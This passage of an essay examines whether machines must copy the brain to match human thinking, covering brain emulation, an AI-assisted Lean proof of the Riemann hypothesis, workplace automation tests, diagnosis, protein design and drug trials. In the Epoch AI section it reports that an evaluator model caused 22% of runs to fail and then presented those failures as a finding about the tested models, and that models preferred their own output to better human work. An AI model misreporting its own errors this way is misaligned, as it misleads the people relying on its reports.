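In 2022 Cheng Lyu, L. F. Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed that the fly adds four such waves. They recorded four groups of input neurons and a group of output neurons. Each input group had a wave whose height varied with the fly's movement along one of four axes, and the output group's peak followed the direction of travel. A model of the circuit gives the right answer only if the wiring shifts each wave by a particular amount. A map of the connections in a fly's brain, which other researchers had published in 2020, contained these shifts. Because the map came out before the full account, "prediction" here means only that the anatomy could have contradicted the model and did not. According to Halassa, disrupting the circuit also impairs navigation while leaving other abilities intact.

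This is good evidence that the fly's brain actually adds directions, and that scientists are not just reading addition into it. It does not show that the brain is digital, since the position of a peak varies smoothly. It also does not settle which systems compute. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the pancreas, too, turns inputs into outputs by rules that matter to the animal. Halassa accepts that serious people disagree about whether his test for representation is sufficient. The disagreement affects how scientists should describe the fly, but a drone that added directions in the same way would find its course regardless of who was right.

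### Claims that the brain cannot be computed

Some critics make the much stronger claim that no program can reproduce what a brain does. Roger Penrose based his version on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose supposes that a program F could prove everything a mathematician can recognise as true. He argues that the mathematician, who trusts F, could see that F's unprovable statement is also true. Since F cannot prove that statement, he concludes that no program can prove everything a mathematician can recognise as true.

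The argument is weak because it assumes that the mathematician knows F is consistent. The unprovable statement is sure to be true only if F is consistent, and a program that captured a human mind would be enormously complicated and would probably make mistakes, as people do. A mathematician who could not tell whether F was consistent could not see that the statement was true, and so would have no advantage over F. Ordinary mathematical work also does not seem to need a power that programs lack, since digital computers have recently proved famous conjectures.

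Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, produce both consciousness and this mathematical insight. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these quantum states would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times shorter than a nerve pulse. Hameroff and colleagues redid the calculation and got up to about 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a pulse. Even if Penrose were right, Chalmers's reply would apply, though machines using the same process would not be digital computers.

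Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for his work on brain–machine interfaces, called the singularity "a bunch of hot air" in 2013. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that the brain's activity depends on electrical fields that act back on the neurons producing them, and that no algorithm can capture the result. Nicolelis also compares the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict because too many parts interact in nonlinear ways.

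That comparison is mistaken because a process can be unpredictable to people and still be computable by a program. For example, a one-line program can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by one part in ten million usually give unrelated results after about 25 steps, so someone who knows the starting value only roughly cannot predict the outcome, yet the computer calculates every step. Engineers also routinely simulate electrical fields. The brain's fields may make it harder to model, but Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to show that these fields follow laws that no program can approximate.

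Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur with a medical background, and Smith, a philosopher, accept that the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics. They locate the obstacle in mathematics. In outline, Landgrebe and Smith argue as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence would have to be at least comparable to human intelligence.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
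3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems, and the brain is a complex system.
5. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. A singularity would require it, so a singularity is impossible too.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that constantly takes in energy, gains and loses parts, changes how its parts interact and reacts chaotically to small differences. They compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, and keep the core argument in a second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). Engineers who build AI without copying brains reject the second premise, but the argument has difficulties even if that premise is true.

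One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of mathematical impossibility counts against the fourth premise. No general formula gives the movements of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity. But computers approximate those movements step by step, and space agencies use the results to steer probes to asteroids. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, cites such missions as a reason to doubt that good enough approximations of complex systems are always out of reach. Landgrebe and Smith also note that a standard neuroscience textbook of 1,696 pages contains almost no mathematics. This is weak evidence that the brain can't be modelled mathematically, because mathematical models of neurons have a long history. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work that included equations for the nerve pulse.

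Simon's best objection is that "emulation" has two meanings. Predicting where a particular hurricane will reach land requires a very accurate model of that hurricane, but creating a realistic hurricane on a computer requires only a typical one. Similarly, complexity might rule out uploading a particular person without ruling out general intelligence. Simon adds that digital systems can be complex too. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce patterns that are very hard to foresee.

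Landgrebe and Smith might answer that an intelligent machine also has to cope with a complex world, which no computer can model well enough. But people do not model it that well either. Simon points out that individuals cannot really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and that imperfect computer models are among their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If people can manage with imperfect models, machines may be able to as well.

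Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will never master human conversation, and they call conversation machines "doomed to fail". The first edition of their book came out a few months before ChatGPT. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Passing a five-minute test falls well short of the open-ended competence that Landgrebe and Smith require, but systems like GPT-4.5 now converse on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with a mathematical barrier to modelling language.

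Their argument about the step from general intelligence to the singularity also depends on conversation. They argue that a self-improving machine would at first have to persuade people to help it, and that only a machine with general intelligence could do so. However, AI companies already use their models to develop new ones and don't need to be persuaded.

Of these arguments, only the claim that no program can reproduce what a brain does would, if true, rule out a digital machine that does the same. None of its defenders has identified a human ability that is known to be beyond computation. The arguments based on the brain's architecture, its neurons and its lack of a programmer describe how brains work. They are well supported, and may mean that a brain takes a lot of computing power to simulate. Searle's argument is about what counts as computation, and a machine could match human abilities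 even if he was right.

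## Whether a machine must copy the brain to match it

The differences between brains and digital computers count against a singularity only with the help of a further premise, which critics seldom state. Written out, the argument is:

1. The brain does not work as a digital computer does.
2. A machine can match human thinking only if it works as the brain does.
3. Therefore no digital computer can match human thinking.

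Neuroscientists have good evidence for the claim about the brain, but the claim about machines is an engineering claim, and studying brains alone can't establish it. A milder version is that the machine may differ from the brain, but its builders must understand the brain first. This requirement would delay AI almost as much, and Kurzweil and Allen both believed something like it.

For centuries inventors tried to fly by copying birds' flapping wings, without success. The Wright brothers saw that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and combined that principle with a petrol engine and propellers. Aeroplanes soon flew faster than any bird, though they still can't land on a branch as birds do. People who want a thinking machine can likewise emulate a brain, borrow some of its principles, or build a capable system by whatever means work. Most AI borrows a little from the brain and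 relies mainly on other engineering.

### How far brain emulation has got

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard that an emulation must behave like the brain for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

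The work starts with a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest complete diagrams are of adult fruit flies. One from 2025 covers a male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 160,000 neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues list this progress:

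| Animal | State of the wiring diagram in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | A complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, only partly corrected |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

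The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first roundworm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Simulations built on these diagrams reproduce some behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu, one of the report's co-authors, and colleagues simulated a fly's brain by giving every neuron the same simple rule for adding up inputs and firing. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and used predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly uses to start feeding. Simulated roundworms can also perform basic behaviours in a simulated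 body. Wiring therefore explains more than a sceptic might have expected. But behaviours such as feeding and grooming are fairly stereotyped, and these models leave out most of what lets an animal learn or change its mood.

An electron microscope reveals little about molecules, including the receptors at a synapse and the channels in a neuron's membrane, which help determine how strong a connection is and how readily the cell fires. The diagram also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers could estimate some of the missing values by recording a living brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, and they usually take 1 to 30 readings a second, too slow to catch single pulses.

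Even good recordings can be ambiguous. Suppose two neurons always fire together and send signals to a third. Connection strengths of 3 and 1 have the same combined effect as strengths of 2 and 2, so recordings of their joint firing can't show which is right. An experimenter has to silence one of the two neurons and see how the third responds. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to do this systematically in small animals, partly to find out which biological details an emulation needs, which remains unresolved.

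Computing power is a smaller obstacle. By one estimate, a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single AI chip can perform, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. AI companies own far more than that. Researchers have already run simplified networks of nearly human size as feasibility tests, but they do not know what values to give the networks' parameters. Kurzweil used his curves to predict the growth of computing power, which has turned out to be the easier part of the problem.

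The history of the Human Brain Project supports Allen and Linden's expectation that copying the brain would be slow. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union began funding the project with that ambition. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 objecting to its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it turned to brain atlases and shared software. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain.

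### What AI borrowed from neurons

The units of an artificial neural network descend from McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neuron, and engineers have borrowed other ideas from neuroscience. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network for recognising images that applied the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, following what Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Later image-recognition systems kept that design.

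Training draws less on biology. For each connection, the standard method calculates whether strengthening it slightly would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this over vast numbers of examples produces a network that no engineer could have written by hand. The method requires precise information about errors to travel backwards through the network, and neuroscientists have not found a brain that does this in the same way. Google researchers working on translation developed the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Its main advantage was that it could process many words at once on graphics chips.

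A typical artificial network ranks near the bottom of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare models with brains. It has one type of neuron, no neuromodulators, and little or no representation of time. Most progress in AI since 2017 has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods, and very little from new discoveries about the brain.

### The premise that Kurzweil and Allen shared

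Kurzweil expected engineers to get much of the software for human-level machines by reverse-engineering the brain, region by region, during the 2020s. Allen and Greaves agreed that his timetable depended on brain science, but disagreed with him mainly about how fast neuroscience could advance.

They allowed that engineers might build an equivalent from scratch, but thought that even this would first require a scientific theory of human cognition. That premise was mistaken, at least for programming, mathematics and much other specialist work done on a computer, because engineers built systems that do such work while basic questions about the cortex remained open. The complexity brake was a good reason to expect emulation to be slow, but it did not slow a method that did not copy the brain.

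Kurzweil was also wrong about the method, and his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks more plausible than his reasons for it. Cannon was right to tell Allen that a singularity does not require understanding the brain, but expected brain scans to replace that understanding. AI developers needed neither. Allen and Greaves could still be right that no singularity will come by 2045, because self-improvement or its spread might stall for other reasons.

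Companies trained AI on an enormous amount of human writing, so a defender of the specialists could reply that it did learn from brains. This is true, and the achievement depends on people more than it seems to. But text records what brains produced and contains almost no information about how neurons produced it. Mathematicians, programmers and writers supplied the knowledge that went into these systems, and hardly any of it was neuroscience.

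### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that expert thinking does not require a copied brain comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of ½. The conjecture matters because these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the conjecture holds, a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

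Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and that it also covers a related family of functions. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

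Nobody had to read the proof to know that it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the conjecture, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, not a similar but easier one. Several separately written checkers accepted every step, and two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false step, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

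In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them, so using Claude Code does not make the tests circular.

Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone, but it does show that a trained network with no detailed resemblance to a brain can contribute to specialist work of the highest difficulty. A critic can still doubt that Claude understands numbers, but that doubt does not refute the theorem, much as Searle's doubts about simulated minds do not refute Chalmers's argument. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program can check answers, so developers can train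 a model by trial and error and reward it for correct solutions.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. In their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a proof of a famous conjecture almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of correct answers could disrupt this process, because mathematicians must still be willing to develop ideas from AI and pass them on.

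The Riemann proof is a good test of this worry. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems, and the second draft had reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers have to rely on the Lean code for the remaining steps. A much shorter version of the code, about 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25. So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true well before they could explain why.

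Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no mathematician can fully absorb. The classification is a fair precedent for a proof that nobody grasps as a whole, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about students, since people worked out every part of it and learned from doing so.

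The medallists' statement is mainly about what mathematics is for. It does not support the premise that a machine must work like a brain, but it does bear on what it would mean for machines to match human thinking. If matching includes finding ideas that people can learn and reuse, a correct proof is only partial evidence of a match. Good's intelligence explosion requires less, because a machine that designs a better chip has improved machines even if no engineer can explain the design, provided that somebody can test it.

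### Work that requires judgement

Many jobs have no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, therefore tried to automate its own work, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch AI would hand over the task.

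*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

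Newer models still fell short in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four others, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

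A model can average 82% without completely succeeding at any task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. An employer who needs all ten must still pay somebody to find and fix the mistakes.

AI models show a similar weakness in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This is a single comparison, but it concerns the kind of invention that an intelligence explosion needs.

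These failures do not support the premise that a machine must copy the brain to match it. Nothing in the tests connects them to missing dendrites or neuromodulators, and the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that training makes a large difference. Judgement may be harder to train because no program can reliably score it. The evidence so far cannot exclude the possibility that good judgement also depends on some principle of the brain that nobody has yet identified.

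### Learning by practice

A surgeon learns by feel how hard to pull a thread through tissue, and a laboratory biologist learns how roughly she can handle a dish of cells. Written instructions convey little of this, so a model that has read every surgical textbook still lacks much of a surgeon's specialised knowledge. A machine could acquire such skill through its own cameras and sensors without copying a brain, but more slowly than it reads.

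In 2016 Google researchers spent two months collecting about 800,000 attempts at picking up objects, using up to 14 robot arms. Simulators can speed this up. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, but the real hand solved the hardest scrambles only a fifth of the time. Robots have improved since then, but living tissue is much harder to simulate than a plastic cube because it stretches, bleeds and varies from patient to patient.

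Engineers may still have something to learn from brains, because people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large language models train on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Needing so many examples is tolerable when they are web pages, but much less so when each one is a surgical operation. However, a thousand robots can practise for a year and share everything they learn. How far sharing can make up for slow learning probably depends on the skill and on how much practice people can safely allow.

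## Medicine and biology: knowledge, experiments and clinical trials

Much of what physicians and biologists know is in textbooks, case reports and databases, and AI systems have learned a great deal of it. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a language model trained for biology. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026), the company meant it to help researchers deal with datasets too large for one person to take in and with the field's division into many highly specialised subfields. A model trained on the literature of every subfield may, in one sense, contain more biological knowledge than any biologist has. That would not necessarily speed up medicine, because a treatment that looks right on paper still has to work in cells, animals and patients.

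### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft tested whether AI can work through a case step by step, as a physician does, and *Science* published the results on October 22, 2026. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the set-up, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the real patient never had a requested test, the model makes up a result that fits the case, so that the gap in the file does not act as a hint. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

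Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play five physicians. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. Playing the five roles, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

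*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases in the published study. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical cases, drawn from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Physicians gained 14 points by looking things up, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how much one person can remember. Most of MAI-DxO's ability seems to come from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6%, and adding the five roles raised this only to 81.9%, although it cut the average cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735.

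The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks, because Microsoft tested its system against generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally send such patients to a specialist or a team. The study therefore does not show that AI knows more than the specialists whose knowledge is in dispute. The simulation also supplies each finding in clear clinical language, whereas a physician has to notice that a patient looks yellow or is hiding something.

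None of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which matter in ordinary practice. If one patient in 1,000 with a headache has a dangerous illness, and a system wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises about 50 false alarms for every real case. The emergency cases are closer to daily work, but patients admitted to hospital are seldom healthy.

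Findings differ on where AI is weakest. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, which physicians need most when they know little about the case. Yet epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that models may be especially useful early in care. It summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. Tests during patients' care should help settle this. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to test how well MAI-DxO can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially'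 like a doctor*.

### Designing proteins

Diagnosis mostly applies existing knowledge, but designing a protein means creating something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can do this by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets in the body, as many drugs do. A partner company, Onava, then made and tested 322 of them. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 35 of these, or 10.9%, bound to their targets.

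Success rates varied widely around the average. There were 18 successes for a target called IL-17A and one for another, TrkA. If each target had about 64 designs, the success rates were 28% and 1.6%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test about ten designs at the higher rate and nearly 200 at the lower one.

RFdiffusion, a specialist AI model trained on protein structures, did better in its developers' original tests, with a success rate of 19% according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The comparison is rough because only some of the targets were the same. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its designs and to choose which designs to test. It did better when it started from working proteins. When it rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70% of the 182 new versions still bound their target.

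This is good evidence that a general model can learn some of what a protein designer knows, since nobody built GPT-6.2 to design proteins. But binding is an early step towards a medicine. As oaoage notes, researchers must still find out whether a protein is stable, binds to anything else, has the intended effect and is safe.

### Help at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled trial by the research organisation Active Site, which tested whether AI can pass on practical skill. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard tasks, such as growing cells. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed all the core tasks, against about 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI,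 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% without it, which suggests a benefit but is not conclusive.

So AI that could explain a procedure gave beginners little reliable help in carrying it out. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may teach better, particularly if they can watch through a camera. The trial also didn't measure the effect on experienced biologists, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from advice.

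### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly argued in 2008 that medicine would not advance overnight even if AI acquired everything a specialist knows. On his blog, The Technium, he called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and then contemplating it, or produce working fusion in a day by studying past nuclear experiments. Somebody has to run new experiments, and living things take time to respond.

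Kelly was writing about people who hope to survive until a superintelligence cures cancer, heart disease and death within a few years. His argument works well against an instant singularity but less well against a fast one, because he also expected AI to speed up discovery and did not estimate by how much.

One reply, the blog post *Think Twice*, argued that superintelligence would be "a fairly big deal". Yudkowsky had developed the main counter-argument a few months before Kelly's essay, in the story *That Alien Message*. He argued that people extract only a small part of the information in what they observe, so a much greater intelligence would need far fewer observations to reach the same theory. AlphaFold is a modest example, because biologists can now often look up a predicted protein shape instead of spending months measuring it.

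Choosing better experiments can save time, but only up to a limit. Suppose there are a million possible explanations of a disease, and each experiment on mice takes three months and has a yes-or-no result. A researcher whose experiments each rule out 10% of the remaining explanations needs about 131 of them, which take 33 years if run one after another. The best possible experiments each rule out half, so 20 are enough, and they take five years. No amount of intelligence can reduce the number below 20, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

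A clever researcher might still cut the five years to three months by designing all 20 experiments in advance and running them at once. That works only if no experiment depends on the result of another and the laboratory has enough mice. Kelly was therefore right that thinking cannot replace experiments, and Yudkowsky was right that it can greatly reduce the number needed. We cannot tell from either argument how large the gain would be in real biology, where many experiments fail or give ambiguous results.

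### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, tried to estimate the gain in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Becker's later chapter has the same title). He imagined millions of copies of an AI system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, able to run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. He rejected both the view that such a system would bring instant transformation and the view that it would change little. He proposed considering the "marginal returns" to intelligence, meaning the extra output from a little more of it, as economists do for labour or land.

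Amodei listed five things that limit those returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, the laws of physics, and constraints that people impose, such as legislation. The first limit applies to cells and animals, for example, which grow at their own pace. But he thought intelligence could gradually make it possible to get around most of these limits. Researchers might invent laboratory tests that reveal what they can now learn only from patients.

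He concluded that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after such a system arrives. His main reason was that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress. An example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists now use to edit genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise it could be used this way. If a lack of insight caused much of that delay, more insight could shorten similar delays.

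This argument is more careful than Kurzweil's extension of computing curves to biology, because it starts from the limits. But it depends on Amodei's judgement that there were many opportunities like CRISPR and that talented people were the scarce input. His forecast of tenfold progress is also hard to apply to new medicines. If trials alone still took eight years, a drug discovered in the third year of his period would reach patients in the eleventh.

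### The stages of drug development

A drug starts as a molecule that affects some target in the body. Chemists improve it and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then test safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

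Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the length and success rate of the early stages in 2010. The figures for the later stages come from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, on trials between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Average years | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5.5 | 35% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
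| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |

Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, so a company needs about 13 candidates for each success.

If a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four for discovery, AI that cuts discovery time to zero would leave eight years and make the whole process 1.5 times as fast. The averages in the table give almost the same speedup, with 16 years falling to 10.5. Even instant discovery would therefore fall far short of making drug development ten times as fast.

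Raising the success rate can matter more. Suppose a team tries one drug after another, each attempt takes the full 12 years and has a 10% chance of success. The average wait for a working drug is 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120 years. Different improvements shorten it by different amounts:

| Improvement | Average wait | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 years | none |
| Discovery takes no time | 80 years | 1.5 times |
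| Success rate doubles to 20% | 60 years | 2 times |
| Both | 40 years | 3 times |
| Discovery takes no time, success rate rises to 50% | 16 years | 7.5 times |

In reality, trials of drugs that fail usually end sooner, and companies test many drugs in parallel, so nobody waits 120 years. A higher success rate means more drugs from the same number of trials, but each successful drug still takes eight years. That delay matters to a patient who is ill today, but medical progress over several decades depends more on how many drugs succeed.

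### What drug researchers and physicians say

Drug researchers had made this point before Amodei wrote. In 2021 Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano calculated that choosing better drug candidates is worth much more than finding them faster or more cheaply, because failures in trials cost so much. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a column for *Science*, agreed that AI companies were often working on the wrong problem. Drugs fail mostly because they are ineffective or harmful, and researchers often can't predict either from what they know.

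Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law. The decline continued while chemists' tools became vastly faster, so it is some of the best evidence for the specialist critics. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley offered the explanation that a laboratory test helps only to the extent that its results predict what happens in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

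Their result also shows how AI could have a large effect. If AI could predict which molecules would work in people, it would address the cause of the decline, which faster screening never did. But a model would need data to learn this, and data from human trials are scarce. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo therefore argues for making trials cheaper and easier to start, so that researchers learn more from patients.

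Physicians have their own reasons to distrust a treatment supported only by a plausible rationale. In the 1980s they often gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die as those given the placebo. A better theory of the heart might have helped physicians predict this harm, but they discovered it by comparing deaths in the trial.

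### How far trials can get shorter

Amodei expected trials to speed up too. He argued that many are slow because they test drugs that barely work, and statistics support his argument. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25.

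Covid vaccines show how fast the whole process can be. Moderna settled on its design in January 2020, within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The main trial enrolled some 30,000 people, and the first analysis came after 95 of them had caught Covid, 90 of them in the placebo group. The process was this fast because the vaccine was very effective, the virus was spreading quickly, and governments paid for companies to overlap steps they usually take in turn. The eleven months after the design were mostly manufacturing, trials and review, although Kurzweil emphasises the two days of design.

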